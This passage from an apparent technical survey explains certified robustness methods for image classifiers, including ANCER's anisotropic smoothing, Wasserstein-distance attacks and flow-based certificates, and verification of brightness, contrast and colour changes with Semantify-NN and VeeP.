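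But a change that involves many factors can have a large ℓ1 norm in the new coordinates even if each factor is small, just as a faint change to every pixel can in the old ones, because the norm adds up their sizes. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (Goldberg, Poss and Shtern, 2025) discusses using a rotated box to enclose an ellipsoid that follows the correlation. The box is an ℓ∞ ball in transformed coordinates. If the ellipsoid has radius R in these coordinates, the smallest such box also has radius R, but an ℓ1 ball needs a radius of R√d to enclose the ellipsoid, which is 55 times as large for a CIFAR-10 image. Changing coordinates therefore helps an ℓ1 ball only if a few factors account for most of each change.

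Goldberg and colleagues themselves propose a set that needs no list of patterns. It limits each feature's change, as a box does, and also limits the difference between the changes to chosen pairs of features:

|δᵢ − δⱼ| ≤ γᵢⱼ.

On an image, small limits on the difference between changes to neighbouring pixels would permit a large uniform brightening but rule out a large change to a single pixel. The limits can come from physics or from experts, which Goldberg and colleagues consider useful when there are too few data to estimate correlations reliably. When the correlations are known, a formula gives the limits. For two features with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the changes can differ by at most 45% of the limit on each feature's change.

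That formula is very cautious in high dimensions if nothing else is known about the distribution. To contain the random change with 99% probability, it lets each feature move by about 22 standard deviations when there are five features, and by about 554 when there are 3,072. The paper applies the sets to optimisation problems, not to image classifiers.

### How ANCER certifies a stretched ball

Randomized smoothing can certify a reshaped ℓ1 ball by reshaping the noise. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, add uniform noise with a different width for each feature, so that the noise in feature i lies between −λᵢ and λᵢ. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of these widths, and let p₁ and p₂ be the average scores, between 0 and 1, that the base classifier gives the top two classes on noisy copies. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every δ with

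‖Λ⁻¹δ‖1 = |δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d < p₁ − p₂.

Eiras and colleagues call this set a generalized cross-polytope. If the gap is 0.6 and two features have widths of 0.5 and 0.25, an attacker can change only the first by up to 0.3 or only the second by up to 0.15. With equal widths, the formula gives the ordinary certificate for uniform noise.

The proof bounds how quickly the averages can change. Raising feature i by a small amount shifts its noise interval up, adding a thin slice of noisy values at the top and removing an equally thin one at the bottom. The interval is 2λᵢ wide and the score for any class lies between 0 and 1, so the average changes by at most 1/(2λᵢ) per unit of change to the feature. If each feature i is measured in units of λᵢ, this gives a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. The average for any class therefore changes by at most ‖Λ⁻¹δ‖₁/2 between x and x + δ, and the certificate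 follows as it does for splitting noise.

Two stretched balls often overlap without either containing the other, so a single radius can't rank them. Eiras and colleagues compare their volumes. With r = p₁ − p₂, the volume is

(2r)^d/d! · λ₁λ₂…λ_d.

They turn this into a "proxy radius", r times the geometric mean of the widths, which equals the ordinary radius when all the widths are the same. For each image, ANCER searches for the widths that give the largest proxy radius, while trying to keep the best ordinary ball inside the certified set. The search starts from the best single width and takes 100 steps, with 100 noisy copies per step.

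The table gives results for networks trained with Yang and colleagues' method. The first two numeric columns give verified accuracy for ordinary ℓ1 balls, and misclassified images count as zero in the averages.

| Dataset and choice of noise | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | ℓ1 radius 1.0 | Average ℓ1 radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same width throughout | 75% | 46% | 0.775 | 0.775 |
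| CIFAR-10, one width per image | 82% | 58% | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, ANCER | 84% | 63% | 0.980 | 1.104 |
| ImageNet, same width throughout | 67% | 0% | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| ImageNet, one width per image | 70% | 46% | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet, ANCER | 70% | 48% | 0.730 | 1.513 |

Most of the improvement for ordinary balls comes from choosing a noise level for each image. Giving each feature its own width adds little on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on ImageNet, though it doubles the average proxy radius there.

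The larger volume barely helps cover changes in brightness. A uniform brightening by t uses t/λᵢ of the gap for each feature i, so the largest t covered is at most the proxy radius divided by d. At the average proxy radii in the table, this bound is less than a tenth of a 1/255 step on CIFAR-10 and less than a hundredth of a step on ImageNet. With a diagonal Λ, the reshaped ball is still symmetric under changes of sign, so it can't represent positive correlation any more than the ordinary ball can.

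Eiras and colleagues state that the theorem holds for any positive definite Λ, including matrices that mix features, but they restrict Λ to diagonal matrices for efficiency. They also derive the volume for the general case, where the determinant of Λ replaces the product of the widths.

Maximising volume would be a poor way to choose such a matrix, because a set that closely follows a strong correlation is thin. For example, if all features have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, using the square root of the correlation matrix as Λ gives a set whose proxy radius is about 0.32 times that of the ordinary ball with the same gap. If the correlation is perfect, the set has zero volume, even though it contains exactly the changes of interest.

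### The cost of choosing noise for each image

A smoothing certificate compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. If the classifier computes its noise widths from the image it receives, an attacker who submits x + δ also changes the widths, and the proof no longer applies.

ANCER fixes this by adding a memory, following an earlier method that chose a single noise level for each image. The classifier stores each image it has processed, along with its prediction and certified set. It then compares each new image with every stored image that received a different prediction. If the new image lies inside the certified set of one of these stored images, the classifier abstains. If the new image lies outside that set but the two certified sets overlap, the classifier shrinks the new set to an ordinary ℓ1 ball that avoids the stored one. For their published results, Eiras and colleagues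 used a stricter rule, under which the classifier abstained whenever the two certified sets overlapped.

The time this takes grows with the number of stored images, and the outcome can depend on their order of arrival. The protection works only if the original image comes first. If an attacker's version arrives first and the classifier mislabels it, the memory stores the wrong answer, and the original's certified set later has to avoid it. Eiras and colleagues report that overlaps were rare in their experiments, and they recommend the method for offline uses where speed is not critical.

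In tests, ANCER took 11.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image to compute ℓ1 certificates, compared with 7.4 seconds for fixed noise. On ImageNet, it took 147 seconds per image, compared with 110. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, ANCER reached 84% certified accuracy and splitting noise reached 72%, but splitting noise gives a deterministic guarantee for a classifier that needs no memory.

### Correlated noise on images

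UCAN, the method introduced in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, extends the result to other kinds of noise. If a smoothing method certifies every δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ R, multiplying its noise by an invertible matrix Σ gives a certificate for

‖Σ⁻¹δ‖p ≤ R,

where R depends on the vote under the new noise. The reason is the same as for merging A into a network's first layer. Measured in the transformed coordinates, the noise is ordinary again, and the original theorem holds for any base classifier. Laplace noise therefore keeps its tight formula, and an ℓ1 ball can take any shape that an invertible matrix can give it.

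UCAN's experiments nevertheless use independent noise for each feature. The UCAN paper attributes this to the size of a full matrix, which has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 22.7 billion for an ImageNet image. As a compromise, it suggests matrices with few independent patterns or with separate blocks of features, but does not test them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022), which covers Gaussian and Laplace noise, also uses independent noise for each feature.

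UCAN reports high ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10. Uniform noise reached 84% at a radius of 0.5 and 76% at 1.5, and Laplace noise reached 46% at 4.0, where splitting noise verified 36.5%. For these results, a small network computes the noise separately for each image, without a memory. The paper argues that no memory is necessary because the noise stays fixed once the method has computed it from the clean image. However, a deployed classifier receives only the altered image and would compute its noise from that. The certificate therefore describes a classifier that has access to the original image, and the scores aren't comparable with those for splitting noise. UCAN's simpler variants, which use the same noise widths for every image, don't have this problem.

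Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *RANCER*, certified sets with tilted axes on CIFAR-10, but these were ℓ2 ellipsoids. The method takes the directions of its Gaussian noise from the Hessian of the loss, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the image, and then optimises the amount of noise along each direction. Its verified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 48%, compared with 43% for ANCER, and its average proxy radius was 0.80, compared with 0.72. It took 19.1 seconds per image, 2.5 times as long as ANCER, and it has to store a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for every image.

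No published work appears to have certified an ℓ1 ball on images with a matrix based on measured correlations. The closest work uses a fixed matrix whose columns each move brightness between two neighbouring pixels. Fixed patterns avoid most of the drawbacks above. Twenty patterns for ImageNet contain about three million numbers, and the classifier needs no memory because the noise is the same for every image.

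### Where the patterns would come from

Some patterns follow from how images form. A column of ones describes uniform brightening, and three columns, each with ones for a single colour, describe shifts in colour balance. Other patterns depend on the image. Raising the contrast, for example, moves each value away from the average, so its column has to be recalculated for every image.

Patterns can also come from data, such as pairs of photographs of the same scene in different light. The relevant correlation is between the changes from one photograph to the other. Neighbouring pixels within a single photograph are usually similar, but this is weak evidence of how an attacker would change them. A covariance matrix estimated from the changes in only 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images has zero variance in at least 2,072 of its 3,072 dimensions, so a set based on it would permit no change in those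 directions.

ANCER and RANCER take the shape from the classifier instead. This is a reasonable way to find out where a classifier is stable, but it can't supply a threat model, because an attacker has no reason to stay within the directions in which the classifier is robust.

### When the patterns are wrong

A certificate can fail to cover a small attack if the attack's pattern is missing from the set. For the three-feature classifier with the columns (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), the certificate covers uniform darkening by any amount below 0.225. If an attacker lowers the first and third features by 0.18 and leaves the second alone, the score falls by 5 × 0.18 = 0.9 and reaches zero. Each feature moves by less than 0.225, but the certificate doesn't apply because the combined change lies outside the set.

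One precaution is to add every single-feature change as an extra column, so that the permitted set contains an ordinary ℓ1 ball as well as the joint patterns. For the three-feature classifier, the limit on ε stays at 0.225 because uniform darkening still does the most damage per unit. The certificate now also covers an ordinary ℓ1 ball with any radius below 0.225, compared with 0.3 for a certificate designed for that ball alone. It still doesn't cover the attack on the first and third features, which uses 0.36 of the budget.

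These extra columns give little protection against small errors in a pattern. Suppose the true pattern on a CIFAR-10 image differs from uniform brightening by 1% in every feature, up in half and down in the rest. For each unit of brightening, the attacker needs about one unit of the brightening pattern and 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7 units of single-feature changes to correct it. The certificate therefore covers only about 1/32 as much of the true pattern as of the assumed one.

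An ℓ∞ margin suits such errors better. The perturbation becomes Az + η, where no entry of η exceeds κ in size, and the worst change to a linear score is

ε·max|w·aⱼ| + κ‖w‖1.

CROWN can use the same sum in its final step. With κ = 0.01, the three-feature classifier's prediction still does not change for any ε below 0.21.

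## What if the attacker moves brightness between neighbouring pixels?

When an attacker moves brightness from one pixel to its neighbour, the second pixel gains exactly what the first loses, so the two changes are negatively correlated. The natural limit on such an attack is the total brightness moved. An ℓ1 certificate suits these changes well if its budget applies to the movements between pixels rather than to the pixel values.

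Suppose the attacker moves a random amount of brightness across each border between neighbouring pixels of a greyscale image, independently and with the same variance s². A pixel away from the image's edge has four borders, so its change has variance 4s². Brightness that crosses a border is added to one pixel and subtracted from the other, so the changes to two neighbours have covariance −s². For neighbours away from the image's edge, the correlation is therefore −0.25. Changes to pixels that share no border are uncorrelated.

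*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general reason to study such attacks. ℓp threat models let each pixel change independently, but realistic changes such as blurring, distortion and shifts of the whole image rarely affect pixels independently.

### The Wasserstein distance and the attacks based on it

The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving brightness, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) turned this distance into a threat model in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. They first normalise each image by dividing every pixel value by the image's total, so the values sum to 1 and each pixel's value, called its mass, is its share of the total brightness.

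Let Πᵢⱼ be the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and let Cᵢⱼ be the distance between them. The 1-Wasserstein distance is

W(x, x′) = min Σ Πᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ,

where the minimum runs over all plans Π that start with the image x and end with x′. A radius of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel, or 5% by two.

The Wasserstein distance can rank changes very differently from the ℓ∞ norm. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with an image of six pixels. Shifting its pattern one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance, even though some pixel values change by the maximum amount. Making every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in the ℓ∞ norm but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because mass has to cross half the image.

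Their attack is a form of projected gradient descent. Finding the exact nearest image inside a Wasserstein ball at every step was too slow, so they used an approximation and let mass move only within a 5 × 5 window around its original pixel. The attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on 25% of images at a radius of 0.01, and cut its accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. Training on the attack raised accuracy at the larger radius to 76%, and accuracy on unchanged images was 80.7%.

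The approximation made the attack much weaker than it could have been. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) computed the projection exactly and reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005. The earlier attack, even with better settings than the original ones, left it at 65.6%. At a radius of 0.001, accuracy was 30.3% under the exact attack and 89.9% under the earlier one. Hu and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist their own attack. At a radius of about 0.13, its accuracy was 94% under Wong and colleagues' attack and 39% under Hu and colleagues' attack.

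The pixel range also complicates Wasserstein attacks. An ℓp attack can clip values to [0,1] and stay within its limit, but a Wasserstein attack is supposed to preserve mass, and clipping removes some of it. When Hu and colleagues combined clipping with stronger attacks, the images exceeded the permitted distance by 50% on average. Hu and colleagues therefore built the pixel range into the projection, while Wu and colleagues corrected the final images.

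### How a flow turns the distance into an ℓ1 norm

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a change to an image by the net amount of brightness that crosses each border between neighbouring pixels. The amount is positive for movement right or down and negative for movement left or up. A list of these amounts is called a flow, and the set of all such lists is the flow domain. A flow for a 28 × 28 image has 1,512 entries, one for each border.

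A flow δ turns the image x into x + Aδ. Each column of the matrix A represents the border between two neighbouring pixels, with −1 for one pixel, 1 for the other, and 0 everywhere else. The permitted changes Aδ therefore form an ℓ1 ball transformed by A, which is the same matrix for every image.

Their central lemma states that

W(x, x′) = the smallest ‖δ‖1 for which x + Aδ = x′,

if the distance between pixels is the number of horizontal and vertical steps. The proof adapts a 2007 result by Ling and Okada. One direction starts from a transport plan. Mass that moves three columns and two rows can travel through five borders, and it then adds the same amount to the flow's ℓ1 norm as to the plan's cost. Movements in opposite directions across the same border cancel, so the flow's norm is at most the cost.

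For the other direction, the mass in any flow can be traced along paths from the pixels that lose it to the pixels that gain it. Each path has at least as many steps as the distance between its ends, so a plan that moves the mass directly has a total mass times distance no greater than the norm of the flow.

A row of three pixels with masses (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) shows how this differs from an ℓ1 limit on the pixels. An attacker moves a mass of 0.1 from the first pixel to either the second or the third.

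| Destination | New image | Flow across the two borders | ℓ1 change in pixels | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pixel | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Third pixel | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The pixel ℓ1 norm adds the sizes of the loss and the gain, regardless of how far apart the two pixels are. If the same mass moved from one corner of a 28 × 28 image to the opposite corner, the pixel norm would still be 0.2, while the Wasserstein distance would be 5.4.

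In a single row, only one flow produces a given change. The flow across each border is the total mass to its left before the change minus the total afterwards. In a two-dimensional image, many flows produce the same change, because mass can circulate around a block of four pixels without changing any value. The lemma therefore needs the smallest flow.

For a linear score with weights w, moving a unit of mass between neighbouring pixels changes the score by the difference between their weights. The largest change within a radius of ε is ε times the largest difference between neighbouring weights. If the three features with weights (3, −1, 2) are pixels in a row, the most damaging move is from the first to the second, which lowers the score by 4 per unit. The score of 0.9, measured here without normalising the image, stays positive until 0.225 units have moved. The ordinary ℓ1 certificate of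 0.3 covers a transfer of only 0.15, because it counts every transfer twice, once at each pixel.

Accurate attacks on real networks are similarly concentrated. Those of Wu and colleagues usually changed only a few pixels. Wong and colleagues had earlier observed that their perturbations followed the shapes in an image, but Wu and colleagues attributed this to the approximation used to compute them.

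### Adding noise to the flows

Levine and Feizi certify a classifier by adding independent Laplace noise to every flow, which moves a random amount of brightness between each pair of neighbouring pixels. Let δ be the smallest flow from x to an attacked image x′. Adding a noise flow η to x′ gives x + A(δ + η), so a vote on noisy copies of x′ is the same as a vote on copies of x with the noise shifted by δ. This shift has ℓ1 norm W(x, x′), and the ordinary ℓ1 certificate for Laplace noise applies.

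If σ is the noise's standard deviation and p is a lower bound on the winning class's vote share, the certified radius is

(σ/(2√2))·ln(p/(1 − p)).

This radius is measured in horizontal and vertical steps. Wong and colleagues used straight-line distance, under which a move to a diagonal neighbour has length √2 instead of 2. To cover their attack, Levine and Feizi divide the radius by √2, which gives (σ/4)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

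The simplest alternative to adding noise to flows is to add it to the pixels and convert the ℓ1 certificate into a Wasserstein one. Moving a mass of t changes the image by at most 2t in ℓ1 norm, so a certified ℓ1 radius of r gives a Wasserstein radius of r/2. For the same σ and p, flow noise certifies a Wasserstein radius √2 times as large as this. The actual advantage was greater, because the base classifier recognised images with flow noise more easily than images with pixel noise.

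Levine and Feizi explain this with the total brightness of a k × k patch, which may indicate whether part of a digit fills that area. Independent noise of variance σ² on each pixel gives the total a variance of k²σ². When the noise is on flows instead, flows inside the patch only move brightness between its pixels. The total changes only through flows across the 4k pixel borders at the patch's edge, so its variance is 4kσ².

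For a 10 × 10 patch, flow noise has a variance of 40σ² instead of 100σ². The two variances are equal for a 4 × 4 patch, and for a single pixel flow noise is worse, at 4σ² instead of σ². Flow noise therefore helps only when the features are larger than 4 × 4, which is a reasonable assumption for digits.

The table gives their MNIST results. The median radius is the largest radius at which the method certified the correct answer for at least half of the test images.

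| σ | Accuracy, flow noise | Median radius, flow noise | Accuracy, pixel noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

The best median radius was 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise. Both are small, since at a radius of 0.0132 an attacker can move only 1.3% of a digit's brightness by one pixel.

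This is partly due to how the radii were calculated. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 noisy copies and a 95% confidence level. With those settings, even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.005 certifies a radius of only 0.0101, which the median image had already reached. They also used the 2019 bound from differential privacy. With the tight radius for Laplace noise, which follows from a general rule that Yang and colleagues proved, the votes behind the best median would certify a radius of about 0.023.

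On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was 0.000223, at a noise level where the classifier labelled 77.6% of unchanged images correctly. This is 59 times smaller than the 0.0132 on MNIST, but most of the difference comes from normalisation. The values of an MNIST digit add up to about 100 on average, so 0.0132 corresponds to moving about 1.3 units, a little more than one white pixel. If the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image average 0.5, they add up to 1,536, and 0.000223 corresponds to moving 0.34 units, about a quarter of the MNIST amount.

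Levine and Feizi also ran Wong and colleagues' attack against their smoothed MNIST classifier. The median radius at which the attack succeeded was about 100 times the median certified radius. The classifier was more accurate under small attacks than any earlier defence, but less accurate under large ones than a network trained on the attack.

The true gap is probably smaller, because that attack was weak. On an MNIST network at a radius of 0.2, Wu and colleagues could only lower accuracy to 82.3% with it, compared with 13.3% with their exact version. They didn't test the smoothed classifier.

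### Running an ℓ1 verifier on the flows

Wong and colleagues doubted that methods that bound a network's outputs could handle their threat model. Many of these methods begin by finding the range of each pixel. In an evenly grey image of 784 pixels, each pixel holds about 0.13% of the total brightness, so an attacker with a radius of 0.01 can move all of any one pixel's brightness to its neighbour. Because the ranges are found separately, they allow every pixel to become black at once, or every pixel to gain several times its original brightness. Wong and colleagues saw the same obstacle for ℓ1 attacks.

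The flow domain avoids this first loss. If a unit in the first layer adds up all the pixels with equal weights, moving brightness between pixels cannot change its value, but separate pixel ranges would allow it to vary widely. A bound computed from the flows correctly gives no change, because the difference between any two neighbouring weights is zero.

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) applies this by writing every image as R + Aδ, where R is a fixed reference image. This map is affine, so it can be merged into the network's first layer, and any ℓ1 verifier that accepts the original type of network can then run on the flows. If the verifier certifies an ℓ1 ball of radius ε around a flow that represents an image, the original network is robust within a Wasserstein distance of ε from that image.

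Even a complete ℓ1 verifier may underestimate the radius because some flows have no corresponding image. For example, if the pixel masses are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a flow that takes 0.3 out of the third pixel leaves it at −0.1. Wegel and colleagues therefore restrict the search to feasible flows, those with R + Aδ ≥ 0 in every pixel. Each column of A adds as much as it removes, so the total stays the same without a separate condition. The feasible flows in an ℓ1 ball form a convex set with flat sides, which some existing verifiers can handle.

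With this restriction, a complete verifier gives the exact Wasserstein radius. By the lemma, every normalised image within distance ε has a feasible flow inside the ball. Every such flow also leads to a normalised image within distance ε, so an adversarial flow exists exactly when an adversarial image does. For one linear classifier that Wegel and colleagues solved exactly, the restriction made the certified radius about 1.6 times as large. Their condition still allows pixels brighter than white. An upper limit on each pixel would exclude those images and add only more linear inequalities.

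They certified a three-layer MNIST neural network on only 100 images with FROWN, an incomplete verifier that builds on CROWN. The certified radii were about four times those of a smoothed classifier whose base network had similar accuracy, around 98%. Wegel and colleagues don't conclude that their method is better in general, because FROWN's bounds, unlike smoothing certificates, get much worse as networks become deeper. Some of the advantage may also come from the older Laplace formula, which reduced the smoothed classifier's radii by a factor of about 1.7 at its best noise level.

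They tried six reference images and found similar average radii, but substantial differences for individual images. They kept the largest radius for each image, which is valid as long as every certificate is sound. The differences are hard to explain because the reference R should not affect the result of a verifier of this kind. If δ represents the image x, a further flow η gives the first layer the input R + A(δ + η) = x + Aη, which doesn't contain R. The differences may therefore come from FROWN's numerical search.

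FROWN is also not designed to track a shared budget beyond the first layer. The simplex method is designed for this, and it could run on flows in the same way. For a 28 × 28 image, its simplex would have 3,025 corners, one for the unchanged image and two for each border. There seems to be no published test of this combination.

Wegel and colleagues also used the flow domain for an attack. Projecting onto an ℓ1 ball of feasible flows is easier than projecting onto a Wasserstein ball of images, and their attack took about 1/160 as long per image as the original attack. Its perturbations were about 1.2 times as large in early tests.

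### Later certificates

Few researchers seem to have continued this work. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, applied Wasserstein smoothing to electrocardiograms, where the signal moves between points in time instead of between pixels. With σ = 0.1, smoothing corrected some of the adversarial examples but had limited benefit beyond a distance of 0.06. Some recordings altered by that much were still hard to tell from the originals by eye. They conclude that time series need stronger certificates.

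Wang and colleagues' certified radii are best read as estimates, because they averaged the classifier's output over 100 noisy copies and describe no allowance for sampling error. With σ = 0.01, even if the classifier gives all 100 copies the same label, that supports a radius of only about 0.012 at 95% confidence, but they plot certified accuracy at radii beyond 0.1.

The term "Wasserstein robustness" can also refer to robustness against shifts in the distribution of all a model's inputs, rather than against brightness moving within one image. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, gives a guarantee on a model's accuracy when the distribution shifts by a limited Wasserstein distance.

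### Changes that a flow cannot describe

A flow never alters an image's total brightness. Normalisation hides this restriction, because an image and a dimmer copy become identical when each is divided by its total. Hu and colleagues divided all the values in MNIST images by 30, which leaves the Wasserstein distance at zero, and the network trained against Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them. They therefore require the attacked image to have the same total as the original. Alternatively, the classifier can normalise every image it receives, so that dimming has no effect apart from rounding.

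Normalisation doesn't help if every pixel rises by the same amount. Adding 0.01 to each pixel of an MNIST digit, about two and a half brightness levels in an ordinary image file, raises the total from about 100 to 108. After normalisation, 7% of the mass is spread evenly across the image, and most of that has moved at least one pixel from the digit into the background. The distance is therefore well above the best median radius of 0.0132.

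The attack by Wong and colleagues moves brightness only within a single colour channel (red, green or blue). Levine and Feizi therefore add separate noise to the flows in each channel, and their certificate applies only if each channel's total stays the same, so it doesn't cover an image that turns redder as it loses blue. Extra columns in A could represent movement between the colours of a pixel, but someone would have to decide how heavily to weight that movement relative to a step to the next pixel.

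Another weakness is that the distance becomes large when brightness moves in the same direction across the whole image. Shifting an image one pixel to the right moves all of its mass by one step, so the distance is 1, or 76 times the best median radius on MNIST. Each flow is small, but the ℓ1 norm adds them all up, as it does with the pixel changes in a uniform brightening.

Hu and colleagues measured average distances on MNIST of 0.3 for a slight blur, 0.5 for a rotation by 5° and 1.0 for a shift by 5% of the image's width. Training against their stronger Wasserstein attack rarely helped with such changes. On MNIST images shifted by 20% of their width, accuracy was 49.3% with this training and 48.3% without it. The main exception was blur on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 35.1% to 69.5% at the mildest level tested.

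Hu and colleagues suggest restricting the threat model to smooth movements, in which neighbouring parts of the image move in similar ways. One version would limit how much the direction and distance of movement vary across the image. They left this to future work because the limit isn't convex and so doesn't fit easily into existing methods for finding attacks.

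## How are brightness, colour and blur changes certified directly?

When a photograph brightens, changes colour or blurs, a single cause changes thousands of features together. The literature calls these changes semantic. An analyst can describe the cause with a few parameters, such as the amount of brightening, and use a verifier to check every setting of them, instead of looking for a norm ball that fits the resulting changes. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine types of everyday edit, including brightness, contrast and JPEG compression, and found that the models were generally not robust.

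### Two numbers that change every pixel

A simple model of brightness and contrast multiplies every colour value by 1 + c and then adds b:

x′ᵢ = (1 + c)xᵢ + b, so δᵢ = b + cxᵢ.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the two numbers b and c determine all 3,072 changes. Setting b to −c times the image's average value stretches the colour values away from that average, as the contrast control in a photo editor does. One column of the pattern matrix contains only ones, and the other is the image itself.

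The three-feature classifier with weights (3, −1, 2) gives the image (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) a score of 0.9. Changing the brightness by b and the contrast by c makes the score 0.9(1 + c) + 4b. If b is between −0.1 and 0.1 and c is between −0.2 and 0.2, the lowest possible score is 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32, so no change within these ranges can alter the predicted class.

A verifier that receives only the range of each feature would fail here. The features can move by up to 0.18, 0.24 and 0.14, so if they moved independently, the score could fall by 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.28 = 1.06, to −0.16. That would require the second feature to brighten and the other two to darken, each by its maximum amount, which no setting of b and c produces.

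### Placing the change inside the network

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, built this idea into a tool called Semantify-NN. It adds layers in front of the classifier that take the parameters as input and return the altered image, with the original image held constant inside them. The extended network has only one or two inputs for most of the changes in the paper, and a standard verifier for ℓp balls can bound its outputs over a ball of parameters.

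For brightness and contrast, the new layer is linear apart from clipping to the pixel range. Colour changes are harder because they are not linear in the red, green and blue values. But if a pixel's saturation and lightness are fixed, each of its three colour values is a piecewise-linear function of hue, which a few ReLUs can reproduce exactly. Rotation is harder still because each new pixel value depends on the angle in a more complicated way. Semantify-NN can handle any function built from units for which the verifier has linear upper and lower bounds.

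An image can shift by a whole number of pixels in only finitely many ways, so Semantify-NN checks them all instead of computing bounds. It cannot do this for a continuous parameter. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that a classifier could withstand attacks at a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90° and still fail at an angle between two of them.

The Semantify-NN experiments used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with five network architectures. The baseline used the same verifiers but converted each semantic change into a ball of independent pixel changes. Semantify-NN certified parameter ranges roughly 100 to 1,000 times as large as the baseline's.

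The choice between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ also matters much less once the inputs are parameters. The framework allows any ℓp norm on them, although the paper describes its own threat models with ℓ∞. With only brightness and contrast, the exact ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii differ by at most a factor of 2, compared with up to 3,072 for the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. In the three-feature example, ignoring the pixel range, the radii for (b, c) are 0.225 for ℓ1 and 0.18 for ℓ∞. The scale of each parameter matters more, because someone has to decide how much contrast is equivalent to a given amount of brightness.

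### Why splitting the range tightens the bound

Even when the first layers describe the change exactly, the straight-line bounds on later ReLUs can be too loose. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(t), for a parameter t between −1 and 1, and the margin is 0.3 plus the first output minus the second. The margin is always 0.3, but separate straight-line bounds on the two units prove only that it is at least −0.2.

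If the verifier splits the range at zero and treats the halves separately, both units output zero in one half and t in the other. Straight lines describe these outputs exactly, and the bound is 0.3. The split doesn't have to be exactly at zero. With five equal pieces, only the middle one, from −0.2 to 0.2, contains the bend in the ReLU, and the bound there is 0.2, which is enough.

Splitting works well here because a single parameter controls the whole image, so halving its range narrows the range of every pixel and, as a result, of most hidden units. Splitting the ranges of two parameters into ten pieces each requires 100 proofs, whereas halving the range of each of 3,072 independent features would require 2^3,072.

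Semantify-NN made its certified ranges another two to four times as large by using a form of splitting that takes little computation. For rotation, its refinements improved on an earlier method's certificates by 50% to 100% on average.

### Choosing where to split

Large changes and deep networks need many pieces, and the verifier can waste hours on pieces of the wrong size. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, tried to predict the right size. In their title, a feature is a property of the whole image, such as hue, and a feature neighbourhood contains every image made by changing one or more such properties by up to a stated amount.

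If there are several properties, the neighbourhood contains the images produced by applying the changes in a fixed order. The order can affect the result. Brightening an image by b and then multiplying its values by 1 + c turns a value x into (1 + c)x + (1 + c)b, whereas multiplying first gives (1 + c)x + b.

Uniform splitting fixes the number of pieces in advance, so some are too large to verify and others are smaller than necessary. Branch-and-bound starts with the whole range and halves any piece it cannot verify, so many of its early attempts fail. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's method, VeeP, uses the results from earlier pieces to estimate how large the next piece can be before the verifier fails, and how quickly the verifier will get through the range.

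They observed that this speed, the width δ of a proved piece divided by the time the proof took, is close to

V(δ) = α·δ·exp(−βδ).

Small pieces make slow progress because each covers little of the range. Large ones can also be slow because their looser bounds require extra refinement. The formula has its maximum at δ = 1/β, so the best width is 1/β or, if the verifier would fail at that width, the largest width it can prove. VeeP re-estimates α and β as it proceeds. If the proof fails even for the smallest permitted piece, VeeP stops and treats that piece as containing an adversarial example. This may be wrong, but everything already certified remains valid.

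The experiments covered brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each method had 90 minutes per neighbourhood.

| Splitting method | Average share of the largest certifiable range | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| VeeP | 96% | 29 minutes |
| Branch-and-bound | 74% | 54 minutes |
| Uniform | 73% | 62 minutes |

Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch-and-bound and 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting. It took 1.2 times as long as an idealised method that is given the best width for every step in advance.

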